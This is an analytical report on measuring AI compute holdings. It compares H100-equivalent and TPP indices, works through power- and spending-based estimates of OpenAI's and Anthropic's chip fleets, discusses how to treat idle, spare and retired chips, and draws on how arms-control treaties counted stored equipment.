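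For the same reason, defining the unit by a number of operations per second is safer than defining it by a chip name. Nvidia sold the H100 in several versions, and the PCIe card version has a dense 8-bit peak of 1,513 trillion operations per second. Dividing by that figure would give totals about 31% higher.

The H100-equivalent's use of 8-bit arithmetic will become outdated sooner than its choice of reference chip. Nvidia's GB300 has a dense 4-bit speed of 15,000 trillion operations per second per package, 50% more than the GB200, but its 8-bit speed is still about 5,000 trillion, so the H100-equivalent gives the two chips the same weight. By TPP, a GB300 is worth 15,000 × 4 ÷ 15,832 = 3.8 H100s, because its product of speed and bit length is highest at 4 bits. Epoch's formula will understate new chips compared with old ones if developers move most of their work to 4 bits, but if they don't,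 TPP already overstates the new chips.

Changing the precision, unlike changing the reference chip, changes the ratios between chips, so old totals are no longer comparable with new ones. Making them comparable requires recalculating the old totals from the number of chips of each model, because a total in H100-equivalents isn't enough to do the conversion.

According to Epoch AI, Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year and reach a total equivalent to 600,000 H100s by the end of the year. The announcement helped to make "H100 equivalents" a familiar unit, but Meta published no formula for the total and never confirmed that it had met the target.

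The 260,000 H100-equivalents beyond the planned purchases were presumably older GPUs and Hoppers that Meta already had. If they were all A100s, Epoch's formula would put their number at about 825,000, since an A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If Meta counted each A100 as half an H100, there would be 520,000. Dean's forecast starts from an estimate of 1.1 million H100e for Meta, nearly twice the company's target. We can't tell how much of that difference comes from the number of chips and how much from the conversion. It is best to treat the 600,000 as a record of what Meta planned and leave it out of any series that uses a defined H100e.

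### One index or several measures?

The H20 has led the US government to consider memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic speed when it restricts chip exports. IFP recommended this change, and under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip exported to China qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

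Applicants must also state how many units of the chip they have shipped to American customers and give five specifications:

- TPP
- memory bandwidth
- interconnect bandwidth, over all the chip's connections to the outside
- the capacity of the memory in the package
- peak power consumption at maximum TPP

They have to explain any changes to these specifications since the chip's launch. This rule would be useful for a chip like the Ascend 910B, whose published speeds vary widely.

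The same rule still uses a single measure, TPP, to limit quantity. The total TPP of the chips exported to China may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers. For a single model with fixed specifications, this amounts to counting chips. If a limit covered several models, the choice of index would matter, and exporters would have a reason to favour chips that are strong in ways the index does not measure. The H20 was such a chip under the earlier rules.

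Several measures can also reveal that a ranking is fragile. Here is the example fleet again, converted to H100s by arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and memory capacity, all from the makers' published specifications:

| Measure | H100 | GB200 | Trainium2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 350,000 |
| Dense 8-bit speed, in H100s | 100,000 | 126,500 | 131,300 | 358,000 |
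| Memory bandwidth, in H100s | 100,000 | 119,400 | 173,100 | 393,000 |
| Memory capacity, in H100s | 100,000 | 116,300 | 240,000 | 456,000 |

The totals for speed and bandwidth differ by only 10%, so for a mixed fleet the choice of measure may not matter much. It matters more when each company uses mostly one kind of chip. A developer with 55,000 GB200s would have 6% more 8-bit speed than one with 200,000 Trainium2s, but the developer with the Trainium2s would have about 32% more memory bandwidth. Dean deals with this by using TPP for most of his forecast and memory bandwidth for the part about running AI agents.

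The argument for a single index is that people want one number and will make their own if they don't get it. It is also hard to tell from five columns of specifications whether capacity has doubled. But a list of chip models can't be recovered from an index, while the index is easy to calculate from the list. The best declaration therefore gives the number of chips of each model, followed by a total in H100-equivalents. It also states the formula for the total, which is dense 8-bit peak divided by 1,979 trillion operations per second, and the rule for chips without an 8-bit mode.

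Companies may refuse to publish the list, because competitors could learn about their suppliers and costs from a precise mix. A developer that wants to keep the mix private could instead publish two totals, one for dense 8-bit speed and one for memory bandwidth. Readers could have seen from these totals that a fleet of H20s was unusual, because a million H20s equal 150,000 H100s in dense 8-bit speed but about 1.2 million in memory bandwidth.

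## Can electric power or spending stand in for a chip count?

Developers are more willing to disclose the electric power of their data centres than a count of their chips, and the press often reports what they spend on cloud computing. Researchers can estimate the number of chips from either figure, but they have to guess which chips the power runs, or what the company paid for them. The type of chip matters because a gigawatt of A100s has less than a third of the computing capacity of a gigawatt of GB200s.

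### From the chip to the building

A chip's thermal design power (TDP) is roughly the most it can draw for long periods. The chip also needs other equipment around it, so the power per chip depends on how much of that equipment we include:

- Chip design power covers the AI chips alone.
- Server power adds the ordinary processors, memory and fans in the same machine.
- IT power adds network switches and the other computing equipment in the building.
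- Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. At a PUE of 1.2, a building draws 120 watts for every 100 watts its computing equipment uses. The table below uses chip figures from Nvidia's specifications, server and IT figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and an assumed PUE of 1.2.

| | Watts per H100 | Watts per GB200 package | H100s in one gigawatt |
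|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design power | 700 | 1,200 | 1.43 million |
| Server power | 1,275 | 1,833 | 784,000 |
| IT power | 1,453 | 2,090 | 688,000 |
| Facility power | 1,744 | 2,508 | 573,000 |

A company with "a gigawatt of H100s" could therefore have 573,000 chips or about 1.4 million. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a whole data centre draws about twice the design power of its chips, which fits the GB200 better than the H100. All these figures are for full load, so metered power would usually be lower.

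### Contracted, connected and active power

Companies also announce power long before any chips use it. Contracted power is the capacity a company has secured, including at sites still under construction. Connected power is what the electricity supply at a site can deliver, even if the halls are empty. Active power is the part in operation.

CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, reports contracted and active power every quarter. In CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, active power refers to data centres that the company operates, and contracted power to capacity it expects to deploy "over future periods". In MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), executives also describe active power as contracted capacity that the company has turned into revenue-earning cloud services.

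| Date | Active | Contracted | Contracted ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 360 MW | 1.3 GW | 3.6 |
| September 2025 | 590 MW | 2.9 GW | 4.9 |
| End of 2025 | over 850 MW | 3.1 GW | 3.6 |
| June 2026 | 1.5 GW | 3.7 GW | 2.5 |
| September 2026 | over 1.7 GW | over 4.6 GW | 2.7 |

In its latest results, CoreWeave (2026) expected to have more than 1.85 GW of active power by the end of the year. Over the twelve months to September 2026, its active power nearly tripled while its contracted power grew by about 60%, so the two figures can't substitute for each other even as measures of growth.

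Contracted power can rise without anyone installing a machine. CoreWeave added about 500 MW of it in the six weeks after June 2026, according to CoreWeave's *Earnings Presentation Q2 2026* (2026). Contracted power may also be years from use. Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* reported that in early 2025, nearly half of CoreWeave's contracted capacity was at six sites where Core Scientific, a Bitcoin mining company, was converting or still building mines. Core Scientific expected to finish the last of them at the end of 2026. CoreWeave also said in its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that over 1 GW of its contracted capacity had no customer yet.

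It is less clear whether CoreWeave's active power is IT power or facility power, but we can check it against the number of chips. In testimony to the US Senate, CoreWeave reported more than 250,000 GPUs on 360 MW at the end of 2024, or about 1,440 watts each. Most were H100s, according to The Next Platform's *CoreWeave's 250,000-Strong GPU Fleet Undercuts The Big Clouds*. The 1,440 watts is close to the table's 1,453 watts of IT power and well below its 1,744 watts of facility power, so CoreWeave is probably reporting IT power. This is not certain, because CoreWeave's early fleet of 17,000 smaller GPUs ran on 10 MW, or under 600 watts each, and any that are still in use would lower the average.

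### Converting OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

Epoch AI converts the 1.9 GW that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025 to 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, as follows:

1. **Rounding.** OpenAI appears to round to the nearest 0.1 GW, so the true figure could be up to 50 MW higher or lower.
2. **IT or facility power.** Epoch gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power, which technology companies quote more often. For the other 10%, it divides by a PUE of 1.1 to 1.7.
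3. **Errors in the figure itself.** Epoch allows for a true value from 10% lower to 20% higher. After these three steps, its central estimate is 1,950 MW of IT power.
4. **The mix of chips.** OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on contracts lasting several years. Epoch assumes that it keeps them, and that each year's additions match what Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier. A longer delay means fewer Blackwells.
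5. **From watts to chips.** Epoch divides the power assigned to each model by its server power, after adding about 14% for the other IT equipment. It then converts the chips to H100e.

The mix in step 4 is a share of power, not of chips. In Epoch's example, Nvidia sells equal numbers of H100s at 1,500 watts each and A100s at 1,000 watts each. If OpenAI adds 100 MW that year, 60 MW goes to H100s and 40 MW to A100s.

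A shorter calculation gives nearly the same total. By the end of 2025, Epoch's model has about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell:

- Power for 1.48 Hoppers and one GB200: 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 ≈ 4,240 watts
- Number of such groups in 1,950 MW: about 460,000
- Hoppers: 460,000 × 1.48 ≈ 681,000, worth 681,000 H100e
- GB200s: 460,000, worth about 1,164,000 H100e
- Total: about 1.84 million H100e

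This is 6% above Epoch's result, probably because it leaves out the A100s, which do much less computing per watt.

The assumptions do not contribute equally to the uncertainty. Changing one at a time from its middle value to either end of its 90% range gives these approximate changes:

| Assumption | 90% range | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | ±34 MW | ±2% |
| IT or facility power | factor of 0.73 to 1.05 | −26% to +6% |
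| Errors in OpenAI's figure | factor of 0.90 to 1.20 | −13% to +15% |
| IT equipment outside the servers | factor of 1.00 to 1.35 | +14% to −16% |
| Delay between sale and use | 0.5 to 2 quarters | −17% to +16% |

OpenAI could have removed the largest possible overestimate by labelling its chart "IT power". Another reason Epoch reads it that way is that facility power would imply a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100e. But that total depends on the PUE: dividing 1.74 million by 1.7 gives about 1.0 million, while dividing it by 1.1 gives nearly 1.6 million, which isn't surprisingly low. Epoch's argument is therefore strong only if OpenAI's sites are inefficient.

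### Checking the result against spending

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. This second model estimates OpenAI's spending rate at the end of each year, then divides it by the price of renting one H100e for a year.

| | Power model (90% interval) | Spending model (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
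| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The agreement for 2025 is encouraging because the two models are based on different facts. But the gap of only 6% is partly luck, because each interval spans almost a factor of two. For 2024, the spending model's estimate is 32% higher than the other model's.

Much of the difficulty is that a stock has a date and a bill covers a year. Anthropic's estimate for the end of 2024 shows how much this can matter. Epoch had no power figure for that date, so it used reported spending of $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, with a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour:

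- Average over 2024: $2.5 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 146,000 H100e
- At the end of 2024: $3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The $3.58 billion is Epoch's estimate of Anthropic's yearly rate of spending by December. Using this rate raises the answer by 43%, but the estimate depends on how spending grew from month to month, which Anthropic has not published. Epoch's 90% range includes rates from $2.7 billion to $4.5 billion.

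Epoch prefers the power model for OpenAI because the company disclosed how much power it had at year-end. That preference seems right for both years. Rounding matters more for 2024, but an error of 50 MW is 8% of 0.6 GW, which is much too small to explain a 32% gap.

### Anthropic's power and its bill

Power and spending figures are less consistent for Anthropic. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending for 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's.

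Epoch AI bases its estimate on the memo but allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It can't use Nvidia's sales mix, because Anthropic also rents Amazon's Trainium2s and Google's TPUs. It assumes that Trainium2s take about 52% of the power and provide 754 H100e per megawatt, while the Nvidia chips and TPUs provide 977. The average is about 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, so an error in that share would have little effect on the total.

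Epoch offers four possible explanations for the gap between power and spending:

- Anthropic's capacity may have grown mostly late in the year.
- Its chips may be cheaper to rent, since many are Trainium2s and TPUs.
- Its chips may do less computing per watt.
- The two figures may follow different accounting rules.

A rough calculation shows how large the first two effects, timing and price, would have to be. If OpenAI's power grew steadily from 0.6 to 1.9 GW, it averaged 1.25 GW over 2025. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, Anthropic's 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 would have needed about 0.33 GW. Steady growth from there to 1.4 GW gives an average of about 0.86 GW, or 69% of OpenAI's. Reducing that to 42% would require either that all of Anthropic's new capacity arrived at once around the end of October or that Anthropic paid about 40% less per watt than OpenAI. A combination of the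 two seems more plausible.

Lower efficiency explains very little of the gap between Anthropic's shares of power and spending, since Epoch's estimate for Anthropic is still 68% of its estimate for OpenAI in H100e. Anthropic pays for the computing that cloud companies use to serve its models to their own customers, while OpenAI did not pay for Microsoft's. Correcting for this, the one known accounting difference, would lower Anthropic's share of spending and widen the gap. Bias in the memo probably doesn't explain the gap either. OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small to investors, and if the memo understated Anthropic's power, the true gap is wider.

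Evidence from individual sites suggests that the power figure is closer to the truth. Epoch estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2s at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100e, and that Anthropic was its only or main user. Epoch thinks Anthropic probably also used a second campus in Mississippi, which would bring the total to between 500,000 and 700,000 H100e. If Anthropic's compute were proportional to its spending, it would have had about 690,000 H100e in total, leaving little or no room for the many Nvidia chips and TPUs it also rents.

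### Why a gigawatt buys more each year

The example fleet from the previous section needs about 424 MW of IT power at Epoch's wattages:

| Chip | Number | Watts each | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100,000 | 1,453 | 145 MW | 100,000 |
| GB200 | 50,000 | 2,090 | 105 MW | 126,500 |
| Trainium2 | 200,000 | 871 | 174 MW | 131,300 |
| Total | 350,000 | | 424 MW | about 358,000 |

Someone who knew only the 424 MW would estimate 292,000 H100e if they assumed every chip was an H100, and 513,000 if they assumed GB200s. If the company reported facility power instead, the figure for the same fleet could be anywhere from 466 to 721 MW, depending on the PUE.

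Shares of a fleet also depend on the unit. The Trainium2s make up 57% of the chips, 41% of the power and 37% of the 8-bit computing speed. Google's chief financial officer said that around half of the company's "ML compute" went to its cloud business in 2025, but Epoch AI could not tell whether she meant power, dollars or computing speed.

Newer chips usually do more computing per watt, so the capacity behind one gigawatt of IT power depends on when the company bought its chips:

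| Chip | Chips in one gigawatt | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1.08 million | 340,000 |
| H100 | 688,000 | 688,000 |
| Trainium2 | 1.15 million | 754,000 |
| GB200 | 478,000 | 1.21 million |
| GB300 | 451,000 | 1.14 million |

The GB300 is newer than the GB200 but has a lower total per gigawatt, because it draws more power at about the same 8-bit speed. Measured by TPP, which counts its 4-bit speed, a gigawatt of GB300s would equal about 1.7 million H100s.

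Power therefore understates a company's growth when the company is adding newer chips. OpenAI's power roughly tripled each year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, while its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI added 1.3 GW and about 1.36 million H100e, or about 1,040 H100e per megawatt, compared with an average of 640 for the fleet it already had.

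### Why a dollar doesn't

A chip's rental price changes over its life, while its power rating stays the same. Epoch AI cites surveys by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that put the price on long contracts in August 2025 at $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200. Both cost about $1.30 an hour per H100e. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100 but cost $1.60 an hour, presumably because of its extra memory.

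Epoch AI estimates that GPU-hour prices then rose by about 30% over the first months of 2026. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). After both increases, a new CoreWeave customer gets 27% less computing for the same money.

Some deals are even further from the 2025 prices. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. If these are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e, at roughly $4.50 per H100e per hour. A budget of $10 billion a year would rent about 880,000 H100e at $1.30 an hour, but only about 250,000 at $4.50. A large developer's bill usually mixes old and new prices, because contracts from earlier years are still running.

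Spending is harder to compare between a company that rents chips and one that owns them. Epoch thinks Google DeepMind's computing costs less than $1 per H100e-hour, because it mostly uses Google's own TPUs and pays no profit margin to an outside cloud company. Alphabet, Google's parent company, doesn't publish that cost separately. It reported $16.76 billion in 2025 for "Alphabet-level activities", which are mainly AI research but also include staff, legal costs and philanthropy. Epoch treats the figure as only mild evidence about DeepMind's chips.

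### What to use, and what to ask for

Active IT power is a better proxy than spending for the size of a large developer's fleet, and works best when nearly all the chips come from one maker whose sales are known. Even then, the 90% interval for OpenAI extends more than a quarter above and below the central estimate. Spending is useful as a cross-check, or a fallback when no power figure exists. Contracted power is evidence about a company's plans. None of these is accurate enough for a legal limit set in chips or H100-equivalents, since an error of a quarter in OpenAI's total is more than 400,000 H100s.

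A few additions would make the published figures much more useful. A power figure should give:

- the date
- whether the power is active, connected or contracted
- whether it is IT or facility power, with the PUE if it is the latter
- the share of the power that each chip model uses

The last item matters most because it lets readers convert megawatts to H100-equivalents without guessing the chip mix. A company that wants to keep the exact mix private could still help by reporting the share of each chip generation.

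A spending figure should include the period it covers and the rate of spending at the end of that period. It should also separate rent from purchases, and chips from staff, buildings and other services. Even with a complete bill, readers need a price to calculate the number of chips. A company that rents chips could therefore publish the number of chip-hours it bought in the last month of the year, for each chip model. Dividing by the hours in that month would give the average number of chips it was renting, without revealing what it paid.

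## Do idle, stored, spare and retired chips count?

Two accurate counts of the same company's chips can differ because one includes chips that aren't running and the other doesn't. These chips may be in a warehouse, waiting for a power connection, kept as spares, or switched off for good. Worldwide, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million were operating.

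Public counts start and stop at different points in a chip's life:

| Condition of the chip | Production data | Sales and ownership data | Estimates from active power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly built | yes | no | no |
| Finished but unsold | yes | no | no |
| Sold, at a server assembler | yes | yes | no |
| Delivered, awaiting installation or power | yes | yes | no |
| Running, or powered and idle | yes | yes | yes |
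| Spare or in repair | yes | yes | mostly no |
| Retired | yes | yes | no |

The production column refers to Epoch AI's data on chip components, in which Epoch attributes wafers and memory to a chip model whether or not anyone has bought the chips. The sales column includes each chip from when its maker records the revenue, and Epoch does not subtract chips that owners later retire.

### Before the sale

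A chip is in production for weeks before it is sold. Epoch AI assumes that the foundry finishes the silicon about ten weeks before the sale and that packaging begins about eight weeks before. In January 2026, Nvidia's inventory consisted of $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of partly built products and $8.8 billion of finished products.

These figures are easy to misread because accountants value inventory at what it cost to make. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. Epoch puts the production cost of an H200 at $3,480, so these chips would appear in the accounts at about $2.45 billion. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (IFP, 2026) gives the price for Chinese buyers as about $27,000. Dividing the $2.45 billion by that price would give only 91,000 chips.

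The same method gives a rough figure for the rest of Nvidia's finished stock:

- GPUs' share of the $8.8 billion, at about 75%: $6.6 billion
- After subtracting the H200s: $4.15 billion
- At about $7,500 to make a typical Blackwell package: about 550,000 packages, or 1.4 million H100e

The $7,500 comes from Epoch's estimate of $6,400 for a B200, plus an amount for the extra memory in a B300, since B300s probably made up most of the stock. Adding the H200s gives about 2.1 million H100e of finished, unsold chips, equal to about a tenth of everything sold up to then.

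Most of the Blackwells probably reached customers within a quarter, since demand exceeded supply. The H200s sold more slowly. Nvidia's recorded sales of H100s and H200s together fell to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. By March 2026, Nvidia had built another 250,000 H200s for Chinese orders, and IFP estimated the stock at 950,000, assuming that Nvidia had sold none of the earlier ones. No developer could use these 950,000 chips, which had more than half the rated capacity that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

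Orders are weaker evidence than inventory. By January 2026, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, but Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, so most of the ordered chips did not yet exist.

A write-down does not show that the chips are gone either. After the United States restricted H20 exports in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down its H20 inventory by $1.9 billion, which Epoch AI converts to between 600,000 and 700,000 chips. AMD wrote down $800 million of its MI308X, another chip for China, then reversed $360 million of that when it got export licences and sold some of the chips, which it had kept in a warehouse at a book value of zero.

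The difference between production and sales can distort growth from one year to the next. Cambricon reported both figures for 2025 along with their growth rates, from which Epoch AI calculated those for 2024:

| Year | Units produced | Units sold | Produced minus sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25,042 | 38,943 | −13,901 |
| 2025 | 127,673 | 117,436 | +10,237 |
| Both years | 152,715 | 156,379 | −3,664 |

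Cambricon's production grew fivefold and its sales threefold, but the totals over the two years differ by only about 2%. Either measure would work for its cumulative total, but a growth rate has to use the same measure throughout.

### From the sale to the first job

A chip recorded as sold may not have reached a data centre. Nvidia and AMD record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Epoch AI notes that its sales figures do not account for assembly time or the weeks or months of installation that follow.

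Installation seems to be getting faster. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware began earning revenue about three months after delivery, but by late 2025 it said "within weeks". In November 2026, Nvidia claimed that its largest customers had brought Vera Rubin systems into production in about one month, twice as fast as Grace Blackwell, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware). Nvidia has an interest in reporting fast installation, and the figure may not be typical of smaller customers. The figure also seems to leave out the time chips spend with an assembler.

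Even a short lag matters when sales are growing quickly. If cumulative sales multiply by *g* each year and chips start work *L* years after their sale, the share in operation is:

operating share = g^(−L)

The world total roughly tripled in 2025. With *g* = 3 and a lag of one quarter, the share is 3^(−0.25), or 76%. That gives 15.2 million H100e, close to the 16 million that Epoch AI gets by looking up cumulative sales one quarter earlier. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for lags of one and two quarters and the formula for a lag of one month. OpenAI's share is based on an assumed 1.74 million H100e in each case.

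| Lag | Operating at the end of 2025 | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| None (everything sold) | 20 million | 9% |
| One month | about 18 million | 10% |
| One quarter | 16 million | 11% |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 15% |

Dividing OpenAI's active capacity by the capacity of all chips sold would understate its share, because the total would include chips that nobody could use yet. Google's total also falls, from roughly 5 million H100e to about 4 million, if chips start work one quarter after they are sold.

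Some figures need no correction for lag, and others may already include part of it. For xAI's Colossus data centres, Epoch uses operating capacity. Amazon said on 5 February 2026 that it had "landed" over 1.4 million Trainium2s, which could mean either delivered or operating. The two readings imply different totals at the end of 2025:

- If "landed" meant delivered, we have to subtract the chips that arrived between 1 January and 5 February. At Epoch AI's forecast of 390,000 for that quarter, this is about 150,000 chips, which leaves 1.25 million.
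- If it meant operating, with a lag of one quarter, those chips had arrived by early November. We have to add the deliveries of the following eight weeks, or about 200,000 chips, which gives 1.6 million.

Epoch AI keeps 1.4 million as its central estimate and suggests an error of perhaps 10%. That seems reasonable, although the second reading falls slightly outside that range. Amazon could have made this calculation unnecessary by writing "delivered by 31 December" or "operating on 31 December".

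Epoch's lag also combines several causes of delay, so it doesn't show how many chips were in transit, how many were waiting for technicians, and how many were in finished servers that lacked a building or electricity. The last group matters most for forecasts, because a missing grid connection can take much longer to fix than a shortage of technicians. A holder could easily report that group separately.

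### Three kinds of idle chip

People call a chip idle when it has no power, when it has power but no job or customer, or when its job uses only part of its speed.

A declaration is clearer if "idle" refers only to working, powered chips that have no job or customer. Chips without power are awaiting installation, spare or retired, depending on why they have no power, and chips that run a job inefficiently still count as running.

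The distinction helps in interpreting claims that all the world's AI chips are busy. IFP reports that Nvidia executives said in February 2026 that even Hopper chips and many of the six-year-old Ampere generation were "sold out in the cloud". Google executives said that even the company's eight-year-old TPUs were fully utilised. These statements come from sellers, but rising rental prices support them. They suggest that few cloud chips lacked a customer in early 2026. We can't infer anything from them about chips still in boxes, and we can infer little about how much arithmetic customers did on the chips they rented.

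Suppose that a cloud company has 10,000 powered chips. Customers have reserved 90% of them, run jobs on those for 80% of the hours, and achieve 40% of peak speed while a job runs:

- Share of chips reserved: 90%
- Share of all chip-hours with a job running: 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%
- Share of peak operations performed: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 29%

The company could call any of these figures its utilisation. Multiplying the number of chips by one of them would give a stock of 9,000, 7,200 or 2,900, even though the machines in the building are the same in each case.

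Another reason to report utilisation on a separate line is that it can change when the number of chips does not. If better software raised the speed of the jobs from 40% to 50% of peak, a total that included utilisation would grow by a quarter. A regulator who wants to know what the company could do needs the full 10,000, because the company can fill empty hours or improve its software without acquiring anything. A utilisation figure should come with a period and a definition, such as "72% of chip-hours in December".

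Idle status can also change from hour to hour, so a snapshot could be misleading. For example, a chip between two jobs at midnight on 31 December is hardly spare capacity. It is better to give each chip the status it had for most of the hours in the last month of the reporting period. This rule would classify a chip that works only at daytime peaks as idle if it has no job for most of the month, but the utilisation figure would show that it did some work.

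### Spares and repairs

Large operators keep spare chips to replace those that fail. An AFP report on SpaceDaily gives an annual failure rate of 9%, which it attributes to a Meta study of its Llama AI model. The report does not separate repaired chips from scrapped ones, and newer hardware may have a different rate. But 9% is useful for judging whether a declared number of spares is plausible.

At that rate, 10,000 running chips have about 900 failures a year, or 75 a month. If a repair takes one month, about 75 chips will be in repair at any time, which is less than 1% of the fleet. A three-month supply of spares would add another 225. An operator might reasonably keep more, since replacements can take a long time to arrive and old models go out of production. The operator might also count whole spare servers, which contain working chips that aren't needed as individual replacements.

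Spares and chips in repair are therefore probably a small part of most fleets, at least compared with chips awaiting installation. Leaving them out would change a typical total by a few per cent. They matter more under a legal limit, because a large exemption for spares would let a holder store new chips without counting them.

### When does a chip stop counting?

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's data-centre chips typically last three to six years, but it does not model retirements or failures. Leaving them out has little effect on the world total so far. The total tripled in 2025, and additions that year were 2.7 times those of 2024, so only about 1.7 million of the 20 million H100e dated from 2023 or earlier. If owners had scrapped all those older chips, the total would be 9% lower.

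Assuming that chips last three years would remove far less of the total. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware and related products was $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023. If all of it had come from A100s at about $12,000 each, Nvidia would have sold some 920,000 chips, or 290,000 H100e, which is about 1.5% of the total at the end of 2025.

Retirements will matter more once sales grow more slowly. If chips last *T* years and cumulative sales keep growing by a factor of *g*, the share that owners have retired is g^(−T), the same formula as for the lag:

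| Growth of cumulative sales per year | Not yet running (one-quarter lag) | Retired after 3 years | Retired after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 24% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Twofold | 16% | 13% | 2% |
| 30% | 6% | 46% | 21% |

At today's growth rate, deployment lag requires a larger correction than retirements do, and how long chips last barely matters. At 30% growth, however, a count that never removes retired chips could be almost twice the true stock. Anyone who plans to continue a series for a decade should therefore record the year of purchase now, so that later editions can remove old chips.

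People disagree about how long chips last, partly because they mean different things by "life". Fortune (2025) reports that the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of spreading the cost of their chips over too many years, which he expected to understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The research firm Alpine Macro replied that such fears were overstated. Both were discussing how quickly a chip loses its value. According to SpaceDaily, Gil Luria of the financial firm D.A. Davidson warned that chips lose 85 to 90% of their market value within three to four years. An H100 that has lost 90% of its value has the same peak speed as when it was new, so depreciation is a poor basis for removing chips from a count.

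Falling value could still lead owners to switch chips off. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar argues that the market for used chips is too small for the number that will be put up for sale, and that a company with limited electricity will do better to use it for newer chips. In December 2025, H100s rented for $2.10 an hour and A100s for $1.35, which he took as a sign that prices had fallen to little more than operating costs.

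The cost of electricity alone does not support that reading. An H100 needs about 1.7 kilowatts of facility power, which costs 17 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Staff, maintenance and the building add to this, but 17 cents is far below $2.10. His argument about limited power is stronger. At the long-contract prices of August 2025, a GB200 earned about three-quarters more per kilowatt than an H100. An owner with a full building might replace working H100s for that reason, although it would have to buy the new chips.

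Events in 2026 have so far contradicted the prediction that chips would be retired early. Rental prices rose, and Nvidia described six-year-old chips as sold out, at twice the age a three-year life would allow. This could change when supply catches up with demand. For now, a total that drops chips after three years would probably leave out many that are still earning money.

Resale can lead to double counting. If one company buys 10,000 A100s and later sells them to another, adding the two companies' cumulative purchases gives 20,000 chips, although only 10,000 exist. Each holder should therefore report the chips that leave as well as those that arrive, and the seller should remove a chip from its total when the buyer receives it. A holder should keep counting a retired chip in its storeroom until it sells or destroys the chip, because the chip may still work.

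### How arms-control treaties count stored equipment

Arms-control negotiators had to decide whether to count a missile launcher under repair or a tank in a depot. They generally counted such equipment toward an overall limit and set a lower limit for equipment that was ready for use.

New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, applied from 2011 until February 2026. Article II allowed each side a combined total of 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and a combined total of 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. A missile launcher was generally deployed if it contained a missile. A nuclear bomber became non-deployed when it went to a repair facility, so it stopped counting toward the limit of 700 but still counted toward the limit of 800. The treaty did not limit the number of missiles kept outside launchers.

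The gap between the two countries depended on which total was used. In the data they exchanged in September 2022, the United States had 22% more deployed missiles and bombers than Russia (659 to 540), but only 5% more in the wider count of launchers and bombers (800 to 759).

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, made a similar distinction for weapons. It allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact 20,000 tanks each between the Atlantic and the Urals, with at most 16,500 in active units. The other 3,500 had to stay in designated storage sites. Article III excluded some equipment from the count, including tanks that were still being manufactured, awaiting export, or decommissioned and awaiting disposal.

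The negotiators saw that the last exclusion could become a loophole, so Article IX limited decommissioned equipment to 1% of a country's declared holdings or 250 items, whichever was greater, and required the country to name the sites where the equipment was held. Even so, soon after the signing, the other parties rejected the Soviet Union's claim that the equipment of three army divisions no longer counted because the divisions had been transferred to naval coastal defence. In 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to make matching cuts elsewhere.

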